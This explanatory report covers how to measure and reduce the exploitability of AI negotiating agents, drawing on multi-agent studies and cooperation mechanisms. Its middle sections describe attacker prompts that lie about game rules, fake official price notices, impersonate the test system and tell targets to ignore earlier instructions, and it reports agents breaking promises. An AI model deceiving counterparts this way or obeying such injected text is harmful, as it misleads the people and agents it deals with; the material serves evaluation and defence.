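- attacker's gain = u_a(φ*, π) − u_a(φ₀, π)
- target's loss = u_t(φ₀, π) − u_t(φ*, π)
- share below the outside option = episodes in which the target gets less than it would by refusing, divided by all episodes

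An *episode* is one complete game or negotiation. In the machine example, the buyer values the machine at 100 and it costs the seller 60. An ordinary seller settles at 80. An exploitative seller sends a false notice that the official price is 110. The table compares four buyers, with surplus given as buyer / seller.

| Buyer's policy | Ordinary seller | Adapted seller | Attacker's gain | Target's loss | Below outside option |
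|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every deal | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Never pays more than 80 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Believes the notice | 20 / 20 | −10 / 50 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Believes it half the time, otherwise walks away | 20 / 20 | −5 / 25 | 5 | 25 | 50% |

The buyer that refuses every deal looks perfectly safe but is useless to its owner. A test therefore also needs to measure how well an agent cooperates with cooperative counterparts, for example by the share of the available surplus that the agent and a fair seller realise together. That share is 0% for the buyer that refuses every deal and 100% for the other three buyers.

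For the buyer that always believes the notice, the attacker's gain equals the buyer's loss, because every episode ends in a deal and every deal creates a surplus of 40. In general, if the two payoffs always add to a constant c, the attacker's gain is [c − u_t(φ*, π)] − [c − u_t(φ₀, π)], which equals the target's loss. A *zero-sum game*, such as two-player poker, is the case where c is 0.

This equality fails for the buyer that sometimes walks away, because a failed deal destroys surplus for both sides. The seller gains only 5 while the buyer loses 25. A tester who reported only the attacker's gain would rate this buyer as nearly safe. The gap can be much wider, as in *Trust-and-Split*, where defectors gained almost nothing but made the cooperators lose most of their score.

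Outside zero-sum games, the attacker that earns the most may not do the most harm. For instance, a constant defector badly hurts generous tit-for-tat but would earn more by cooperating. To cover malicious attackers as well as greedy ones, a tester must also look for the attacker that maximises the target's loss.

The share of deals below the outside option measures how often the agent accepts a deal it should have refused. It misses milder exploitation. A buyer that pays 99 for the machine gives up nearly all its surplus but still scores 0%.

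### Incentives to deviate

Game theorists often evaluate the policies of all players together instead of picking out one target. *NashConv* adds up how much each player could gain by changing only its own policy:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max u_i(π_i′, π_−i) − u_i(π)]

π stands for all players' policies, π_−i for the policies of everyone except player i, and the maximum is over every policy π_i′ available to player i. NashConv is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which compares learning methods on small versions of poker, divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability.

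In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs add up to zero, so *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a general game-playing program, leaves them out and writes exploitability as the average of what the two best responses earn. This formula fails in other games. For example, two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma each get 1 point, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so their exploitability should be 0, but the formula gives 1.

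Low exploitability is a strong guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium player's average result against any opponent is at least as good as the best it can ensure. *Student of Games* cautions that the guarantee means less in other games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally defined exploitability only for two-player zero-sum games, then extends the definition to more players.

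If both players cooperate in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each could gain 2 points by defecting, so NashConv is 4. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector can't gain by switching and the cooperator could gain 1 point, so NashConv is 1. The pair in which one player exploits the other gets the better (lower) score because NashConv measures how much the players could gain by changing their own strategies, not how much harm they have suffered.

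When the game repeats, players can earn high payoffs and still have little to gain by deviating. For example, two tit-for-tat players with a discount factor of at least 2/3 cooperate throughout and have a NashConv of zero.

The sum can also make it unclear which players have the incentive. NashConv is 7 both when seven players could each gain 1 point and when one player could gain 7 and the others nothing. *Projected Exploitability Descent* contrasts such sums with a measure that takes the largest individual incentive, which would be 1 in the first case and 7 in the second.

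### Searching for a best response

The formulas all assume that the tester knows the best response. Nobody can compute it for agents that exchange free text, because there are far too many possible messages, so testers use the strongest attacker they can find. The true best response earns at least as much as any attacker they try, so the result is a lower bound on the most an attacker could earn. A low number may mean the target is robust or the search was poor.

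The easiest method is to test the agent against a fixed set of opponents and keep the one that wins the most from it. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show how misleading this can be. They trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across all players' hidden hands. The table gives results for the smallest two-player version.

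| Opponent | Hands | Won by Solly | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | $19 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | $9 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 |

Anyone who had tested Solly only against the two language models would have concluded that it was hard to beat. (The result against people could easily be due to chance, but the loss to the exploiter is four times its standard error.)

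Dewey and colleagues trained the exploiter by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of Solly. Freezing Solly makes the problem much easier because the exploiter learns in an environment that never changes. A network with four times as many units per layer found nothing better, which suggests that the exploiter's size wasn't limiting the result. Dewey and colleagues still call the result a lower bound, since a different training method might find more.

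Training an opponent with reinforcement learning can also reveal how much more a soft negotiator would give up. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), buyers faced a seller desperate for a quick deal. A 30-billion-parameter buyer earned an average reward of about zero before training and 0.70 after it, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 closed more deals (89% against 77%) but got much less from them. A tester who used GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have missed nearly half of the reward the trained buyer obtained.

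The search has to start again for each target. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves for two negotiation games that no single policy is the best response to every opponent. For example, if one seller accepts any price above its cost of 60 and another walks away from any opening offer below 80, a buyer that can't tell them apart has no opening offer that is best against both. The paper also finds that language models may fail to adapt to an opponent even when given the history of earlier negotiations and instructions to use it, so telling a model to exploit its counterpart is a weak substitute for a search.

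*Prompt search* is a middle option between testing against a fixed set of opponents and training an attacker with reinforcement learning. Testers leave the attacking model unchanged and search for the instructions with which it gains the most. This works with models that testers can access only through a paid service, but it misses any strategy that the attacking model can't carry out from instructions.

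With any method, the measured exploitability depends on what the attacker knows about the target. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which seven powers fight over Europe without talking to one another. To approximate a best response, the attacker sampled a few possible moves each turn, simulated the other players' replies, and chose the move with the best estimated outcome.

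The strongest attackers, which used the target's own estimates of how good each position was, won 48% of their games against six copies of the target. An equally good player would win about 14%. Training the target further hardly changed the attackers' win rate, but it did reduce *few-shot exploitability*, which is measured with an attacker that sees only a few samples of the target's play and takes its estimates from a different agent. This weaker attack is closer to what a stranger in a market could do, while the stronger one is closer to what a rival could do after copying the agent.

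Chance can instead make an agent look more exploitable than it is. Suppose a search tries twelve equally good prompts and measures each one's average profit with a standard error of 2 points. The best-looking prompt will appear about 3.3 points better than it is, on average, because the tester picked the luckiest one. Testers can avoid this error by running the winning prompt in a fresh set of episodes and reporting only those results.

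### Coalitions in Welfare Diplomacy

With more than two players, attackers can also join forces. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages and have a different goal. Each year, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. Players therefore score more by disarming, but a disarmed player can't defend its centres.

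Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, early disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium if the others respond to an attack by rearming and seizing the attacker's centres. The exception is disarmament two years before the end, when an attacker has enough time to profit but the others have too little time to retaliate. High welfare and low exploitability are therefore compatible in principle.

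They estimated exploitability by a coalition as

E = max over coalitions C of min over members i of [u_i(C attacks) − u_i(nobody attacks)].

The formula scores a coalition by the minimum gain among its members, because a member that gained nothing would have no reason to join. It then takes the maximum score across coalitions. If two attackers gain 6 and 2 points, their coalition scores 2, while a lone attacker that gains 5 scores 5, even though the pair gained more in total. The formula leaves out how much the other players lose.

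Mukobi and colleagues first tried instructing language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than borrowing a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for conquest. The final attackers switched between the two:

1. They played like an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units left, or three years had passed.
2. They then used the trained policy to seize supply centres.
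3. Once an attacker had more than ten centres, or two years remained, they went back to the GPT-4 policy to disarm and collect points.

A single attacker could profit. The targets disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a common defence, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attackers long after the invasions began. Adding a second attacker lowered the score because the two had to share their conquests, so the lower score isn't evidence that the targets defended themselves better.

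To measure cooperation, Mukobi and colleagues had seven copies of each agent play together and calculated the group's *Nash welfare*. They multiplied the players' average yearly points, then took the seventh root to return the result to the scale of one player's points. If any player averages zero points, the score is zero, so a group can't do well by sacrificing a member. GPT-4 had the highest welfare of the models tested, but its agents didn't deter attackers.

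These results are outdated because the models date from 2023 or earlier. Each set of attackers also played only one game. Playing against copies measures only how well an agent cooperates with itself, which may be a poor predictor of how it deals with a stranger that follows a different norm.

### Regret over which agent to send

An owner choosing between agents needs to know how they compare. In a paper presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Smithline and colleagues treated this choice as a *meta-game*, in which each owner picks an agent to send. They had agents negotiate over items that each side valued differently, estimated the payoffs for every pairing, and then looked for equilibria of the meta-game.

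In such an analysis, an agent's *regret* is how much more its owner could have earned by sending a different agent if the other side's choice stayed the same. In the negotiation over the machine, when the other owner sends a late conceder, an early conceder earns its owner 8.4 and a late one earns 13.9. The early conceder's regret is 5.5, and the late conceder's is zero.

Agents can have zero regret and still reach a poor outcome, since two late conceders earn less than two early ones. Smithline and colleagues therefore also report welfare and *envy-freeness* (neither side would rather have the other's share).

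Regret covers only the agents in the comparison, here nine language-model variants, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and some agents that follow simple fixed rules. This is the fixed-set method again, so adding a new agent could raise every agent's regret. A rigid fixed-rule strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best balance of welfare and fairness.

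Developers have since replaced the models in that ranking. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that models shift from fair to exploitative play as they become more capable, and that this shift occurs within the current frontier. An agent that could match the opponents of 2025 may therefore lose to a newer one, so the meta-game needs new entrants whenever developers release new models.

### Attackers trained on profit

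Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, applied prompt search to six models in four small economic games. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers often write the attacks by hand or have another model judge whether an attack succeeded. This search used only the attacker's average profit.

The search followed these steps:

1. Start with a pool of prompts for the attacker.
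2. Generate several variants of each prompt.
3. Play several episodes with each variant against the unchanged target and average the attacker's surplus.
4. Keep the most profitable variants as the new pool.
5. Repeat, and finally return the most profitable prompt.

GPT-5.2 played the attacker against every target. Each search ran for five rounds, and each round kept four prompts and produced three variants of each, so a search tried at most about 60 variants. The baseline attacker was also GPT-5.2, with plain instructions to maximise its own payoff. Wang and colleagues then ran 20 new episodes per condition.

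| Game | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | Two agents divide 100, and a deal costs each of them 30 |
| First-price auction | Two bidders value an item at 30 each; the higher sealed bid wins and the winner pays it |
| Bilateral trade | A buyer values a computer rental at 80, and the seller's cost is 40 |
| Shared project | Two agents value a project at 70 each; it needs 100 in total, and they get refunds if it falls short |

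In each game, the agents had up to ten turns to send messages and act. Unlike in the classic ultimatum game, either side could make proposals. An agent could always secure a payoff of at least 0, for example by refusing a deal or contributing nothing. The researchers excluded episodes with invalid moves, so the results reflect bad decisions rather than formatting errors.

In ultimatum bargaining, a deal produces a surplus of 40, so an even split gives each side 20. The baseline attacker got about 20 from every model. The optimised attacker got far more. The table shows average surplus per episode.

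| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 despite a cost of 30, so it lost 25 when it could have refused and lost nothing. False rules had also deceived the model in *Trust-and-Split*, but that attacker needed reinforcement learning, while this one needed only a better prompt.

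GPT-5.2's own average is much worse than Kimi-K2's, even though GPT-5.2 looks like the most robust target by the attacker's average alone. The two sides' surpluses add up to 26, not 40, which fits 13 deals in 20 episodes if both averages come from the same episodes. In those 13 deals, the attacker would have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. The published spread of the attacker's results also fits 13 deals at nearly the same price and 7 refusals. If so, GPT-5.2 ended below its outside option 65% of the time.

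If all the baseline episodes ended in deals, GPT-5.2's baseline was about 19.8 points, so it lost about 33 points while the attacker gained only 19. GPT-OSS lost 44.5 points, and the attacker gained the same amount. GPT-5.2's refusals therefore limited the attacker's gain more than GPT-5.2's own loss.

The paper's captions say the 95% intervals are for the attacker's gain, but the printed numbers centre on its surplus after the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 25.3 to 52.9, around the surplus of 39.1, while the gain was 18.9. Subtracting the baseline average gives a range of roughly 5 to 33 for the gain, though this leaves out chance variation in the baseline. The intervals also cover only variation between episodes, and another search might have found a stronger or weaker attacker.

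The attacker's surplus rose for every model in the other three games too.

| Target | Auction: before / after | Trade: before / after | Project: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 60.3 | 14.5 / 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 / 20.5 | 25.7 / 48.8 | 21.0 / 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 / 24.1 | 24.6 / 48.5 | 17.3 / 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 / 27.6 | 24.8 / 45.3 | 16.0 / 37.8 |
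| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 / 27.4 | 19.7 / 40.5 | 19.8 / 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 / 16.8 | 17.9 / 36.8 | 16.5 / 31.3 |

In the trade game, a target loses money on average when the attacker averages more than 40, and this happened to five of the six models. In the project game, GPT-OSS paid the full 100 for something it valued at 70, and the attacker paid nothing.

The auction needs a different measure because a bidder that loses gets 0, the same as if it had never entered. The share below the outside option therefore stays at zero even if the attacker tricks the bidder into bidding nothing. Wang and colleagues instead looked at whether the attacker won for almost nothing. Against GPT-OSS, the attacker averaged 29.2 out of a possible 30. GPT-OSS could have won nearly all of that itself by bidding just above the attacker's price.

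### What the attackers wrote

Some attackers used ordinary hard bargaining. They opened with extreme offers, invented competing suppliers or asked for the lowest acceptable price. In the project game, one attacker claimed its matching budget was fixed at 20 but later came up with 40.

Other messages contained lies about the game itself. One said the display had swapped the two shares, so that an offer of 5 was really 95. In the auction, a fake notice said that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the trade game, a made-up price index gave 18 to 30 as the approved range for rentals, well below the seller's cost of 40. Another message said that the evaluators would penalise haggling.

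Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, but their examples only partly support this. In all four games, some messages impersonated the system running the test, and several told the target to ignore its earlier instructions. The researchers grouped the messages by similarity but didn't report how often each type appeared or how much it earned, so the examples don't show which tactics caused the damage.

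Appeals to a benchmark or an evaluator may also work better in a laboratory than in a shop, where the target has less reason to think it is being graded. A real attacker would probably impersonate a payment service or a marketplace instead. The study doesn't measure whether that would work as well, but researchers could test this with the same search, since it keeps whatever wording earns the most.

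### Hardening against known attacks

Wang and colleagues then used the attacks to improve the targets. They collected the episodes in which a target ended with a negative surplus or, in the auction, the attacker gained at least 25. The target model read these episodes and wrote a short list of rules for avoiding its mistakes. The researchers added the list to the start of its prompt and left the model unchanged.

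They tested each hardened target against the same attacker as before. The table gives the target's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining.

| Target | Before hardening | After hardening | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 | 29.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 | 22.4 |

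Every model moved from a loss to a gain. Average surplus also became positive in the trade and project games, and no attacker gained 25 or more in the auction.

Much of this improvement could come from refusing offers. Rejecting every offer would have raised GPT-OSS's average from −25 to 0, which is 25 of the 32 points. To gain the other 7, it must also have closed some acceptable deals. None of the hardened models came close to the 20 points of an even split, though a fixed attacker that keeps demanding too much may make an even split impossible.

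The main test doesn't show how the hardened targets would treat a fair counterpart. A rule such as "reject any claim about official prices" would stop the fake index but might also make the agent reject a real tariff. Running the hardened targets against the baseline attacker would have been an easy check, since that attacker had settled near an even split with all of them.

Testing against the same attacker also shows only that the rules block attacks the target has already seen, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for new ones. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most hardened targets still did well after a new search for attacks, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and hardening. They give no figures, so this is much weaker evidence than the results in the table.

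### A short test protocol

A test is informative only if the agent is playing the game the tester intended. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers and a language model to write everyday scenarios with the structure of particular games. Only about a third of the model's prisoner's dilemmas passed the crowdworkers' review, and the reviewers were unreliable, with a false-positive rate of up to 85% for this game. Current models probably write better scenarios, but a scenario with the wrong structure would make a sensible choice look like exploitation.

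A developer could combine the measures as follows:

1. **Check the payoffs.** Write down each side's payoff for every outcome, including refusal. For a prisoner's dilemma, confirm that both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, that each gains by defecting whatever the other does, and that this gain comes at the other's expense.
2. **Measure cooperation.** Have the agent play a fair counterpart that isn't a copy of itself. Record how often they reach a deal, how much of the available surplus they realise, and how they divide it. Put an agent that always refuses through the same test for comparison.
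3. **Try simple opponents.** Include one that always defects, one that concedes late, one that lies about the rules and one that impersonates an authority. These find the worst weaknesses cheaply.
4. **Search for a best response.** Freeze the agent and search for an attacker that maximises its own profit, then for one that maximises the agent's loss. Use the same attacking model and the same number of practice episodes for every agent under comparison, and state what the attacker could see.
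5. **Play new episodes.** Report the attacker's gain, the target's loss, the share of episodes below the outside option and the share without a deal, each with its own interval. If none of 20 episodes goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure.
6. **Repeat after every change.** Search for new attackers after a change to the prompt, the model or the tools, and measure cooperation again. If losses fall only because the agent now turns down fair deals, undo the change.

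For a group of agents, step 4 should also include coalitions and list each attacker's gain and each target's loss separately. NashConv can supplement these figures when the tester controls all the agents and wants to know whether any owner has a reason to replace an agent.

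## Rules and limits that reduce exploitation

A developer who finds that an agent is exploitable can train it to reciprocate, as Advantage Alignment does, or add warnings to its prompt, as Wang and colleagues did. Either way, the agent still has to make the right choice in a situation that a counterpart may have designed to mislead it. Owners and marketplaces can also change the rules of the interaction so that a bad choice does less harm, or so that even a selfish agent benefits from cooperating.

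### Limits that the model can't override

The simplest safeguard is a program that checks every deal before it takes effect. When Wang and colleagues had two agents divide 100, with a cost of 30 to each agent, GPT-OSS accepted a share of 5 and lost 25. If a program had refused any share below 30, no message could have caused that loss. But an attacker could still offer exactly 30 and keep 70. After costs, the target would gain nothing and the attacker would take the whole surplus of 40.

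A higher minimum secures part of the surplus but loses some deals. Suppose half the counterparts have a cost of 30 and half have a cost of 50. Each counterpart offers the lowest share that the program accepts, unless the counterpart would lose money on the deal.

| Minimum share | Target's gain, counterpart's cost 30 | Target's gain, counterpart's cost 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
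| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 25 | 0 (no deal) | 12.5 |

The best minimum therefore depends on what counterparts can afford, which the owner may have to learn from past deals.

The program also has to read the terms from the deal itself. One of Wang's attackers passed off an offer of 5 as 95. A program that read the actual share would have rejected the offer, but the lie would have worked if the program had relied on the model to report the share. A minimum wouldn't have helped in the auction, where the targets lost by bidding too little. There, a program would have to calculate the bid.

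Caps on total spending limit how much an agent can lose. If an agent's only limit is $400 per purchase, a dishonest translator could send the same $400 invoice five times and collect $2,000. A monthly cap of $600 would stop the second payment, though the owner could still lose up to $600 a month.

Pactum's AI agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The suppliers' negotiators are still people, so this example doesn't show how well the limits would hold against an AI agent that searched for weaknesses in them.

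The same report suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment. A person would probably notice a share of 5 out of 100, but a slightly bad price is harder to spot. Participants in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as no less fair than the stronger model's. Approval requests would be more useful if they included competing quotes.

People also can't review everything. If an agent makes 200 purchases a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day. An owner could review only purchases above $1,000, but a counterpart that knew this could split a $5,000 order into six parts. Applying the threshold to the total paid to each counterpart would prevent this, as long as the counterpart can't trade under several names.

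### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Limits protect one side of a deal. A *cooperation mechanism* changes the game for everyone, so that even selfish agents can do best by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four such mechanisms. Their prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
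| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Repetition** means that the same players meet again, so they can retaliate against a defector, as the tit-for-tat strategy does. In CoopEval, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, for an average of five rounds. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile once that chance reaches 50%.

In a **reputation** system, players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's history. If an honest player meets a known defector with an average of four more rounds to come, later partners will cooperate with that player only if they consider it honest.

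| Response to the defector | Points now | Later points if partners mistake punishment for cheating | Later points if partners recognise punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Defect | 1 | 4 | 8 |

An honest player scores 8 points if it lets a defector exploit it. Punishing the defector earns it 9 points if partners can tell punishment from cheating, but only 5 if they can't. CoopEval tested a basic version of reputation, Reputation−, which shows the partner's recent interactions. The fuller version, Reputation+, adds the histories of the partner's former partners, which help explain why the partner defected.

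**Mediation** lets players delegate their moves to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With this mediator, a player never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and earns more when the other player also delegates. A player can therefore offer to cooperate without risking a payoff of 0.

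**Contracts** add payments between the players. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns 2 and defection 1, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. With mediation or contracts, the players can reach the better outcome in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing its policy at any point, even one that the game never reaches. This rules out threats that a player would be better off not carrying out. The same holds for Repetition and Reputation+ if further rounds are likely enough. With Reputation−, the players can reach the better outcome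 only in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and this is also true of all the repeated versions when players see only a limited history, as they did in the experiments.

In the proof, all agents play the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if any of them deviates. This shows that cooperation is possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the agents may still all defect.

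### How the mechanisms compared

CoopEval tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. They played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winning design.

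Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three social dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers name prices from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower price, but the one who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The public goods game had three players. In the table, a score of 0 is the result if everyone defects, and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

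| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
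| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and it scored −0.13, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected. Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game because they can penalize the free-rider alone, while a player that retaliates by withholding its contribution also hurts the other cooperators.

Reputation+ did worse than Reputation−, although in theory it should have done better. Its longer histories may have confused the models, which often gave uncertainty about other players as a reason for their choices. The models also had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, so a reputation system with an explicit norm might do better.

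The ranking was different in a fifth game, the *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. Reputation− did best, averaging 4.96 of the 5 points available from full cooperation. Contracts did worst, averaging 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen handled them badly. Introducing contracts where agents only need to coordinate may therefore make coordination harder for weaker agents.

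The last column comes from a simulation in which owners switch to models that earn more. All six models started with equal shares, and the better earners gained share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this switching removed GPT-4o and most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal.

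Those high scores went mainly to the models that spread. GPT-4o scored only 0.25 against the final population under mediation and 0.37 under contracts. An owner who keeps a weak agent could therefore miss most of the gains, even in a market where agents cooperate almost perfectly.

Average scores also may not show who gains from a contract. Contracts had the highest average score of any mechanism, but in the public goods game Claude averaged 0.85 points with them, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone contributes. The six models together averaged 1.44, so nearly everyone must have contributed, and most of the gap between Claude and Qwen probably came from payments that the contracts required. Claude's results varied widely across the three repeats, and a few bad contracts may explain its low average.

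None of the models in CoopEval were instructed to deceive the others or trained to exploit them. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes continuing work to test the mechanisms against deceptive or exploitative adversaries, and to test whether stronger agents can exploit weaker ones under them. CoopEval shows that mechanisms can help self-interested models cooperate, but it doesn't yet show that they protect an agent from a determined attacker.

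An attacker could start by proposing a harmful contract or mediator. One sample contract in CoopEval's published prompts charges a player 2 points for choosing the first move and pays 5 points for choosing the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first move is to cooperate, so a lone cooperator under this contract would score −7 points and the defector 10. Without a contract, the cooperator cannot score below 0. A sample mediator in the prompts always plays the first move for anyone who delegates, so a defector could take 3 points from a player who delegated alone.

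A program can easily find both errors by calculating every outcome before the agent signs. In the trust game, most models' contracts made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, so this check would be useful even when every participant is honest.

Tewolde also reports early tests of a mechanism that tells agents how similar they are, on the theory that similar agents can expect each other to make the same choice. Models generally cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher. Random scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful evaluation, so a counterpart might be able to win cooperation with a made-up score.

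### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

CoopEval's contracts set one payment for each possible move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents work out more detailed terms in conversation. Two agents each had to cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One had almost only red chips and the other almost only blue. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, and each remaining chip earned 5.

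In the main version, an agent could promise chips for its partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise. Agents without a contract failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some agents failed because they had no suitable chips left.

Wyse and colleagues then gave the agents up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before the game started. They tested three kinds:

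- **Coded tile contracts.** A separate model turns the agreement into a list of squares, with who pays for each. Both agents have to accept the list. Software then makes the payments automatically, and an agent that can't pay gets a final score of 0.
- **Natural-language tile contracts.** The negotiation itself serves as the contract. Before each move, the separate model reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
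- **Points contracts.** The agents agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reaches the goal, and software makes the transfer at the end.

Coded tile contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

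The natural-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but both kinds usually covered too few for both agents to finish. Agents with natural-language contracts arranged fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed. A vague agreement can therefore do harm even when nobody breaks it, by leading agents to skip trades they still need.

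On other boards, one agent could finish alone while its partner needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger one's. Suppose the stronger agent can score 70 alone and its partner 0. If the stronger agent covers one of its partner's moves, it scores 65 and the partner scores 75. If the partner then gives it 10 points in return, the stronger agent ends with 75 and the partner with 65, so both gain. The agents seldom used tile contracts this way. About half of these contracts assigned each side the same number of squares, even though only one side needed help.

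Points contracts were more one-sided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one agent received points from the other, and with the Qwen models this happened on 74%. The stronger agent gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Enforcement makes both sides keep to the terms, even if one side should have refused them.

Every agent negotiated with a copy of itself, so the experiment can't show what happens when a strong model drafts a contract for a weak one, or when a counterpart deliberately uses ambiguous wording. Most models also played each board only once per contract type.

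### Identity and recourse

Contracts and reputations are of little use if an agent that cheats can return under a new identity. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point at first (3 instead of 2), then loses 1 point per round as later partners retaliate. If switching to a new identity loses it less than 1 point, it can switch each time, defect in every round and still score more than it would by cooperating. Reid and colleagues note that reputation depends on persistent identity.

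Markets can discourage this by making newcomers earn trust. In CoopEval's reputation games, however, the models cooperated more with agents that had no history than with agents that had cooperated in the previous round. No agent had a history in the first round, so the models may have been reacting to the start of the game rather than to newcomers.

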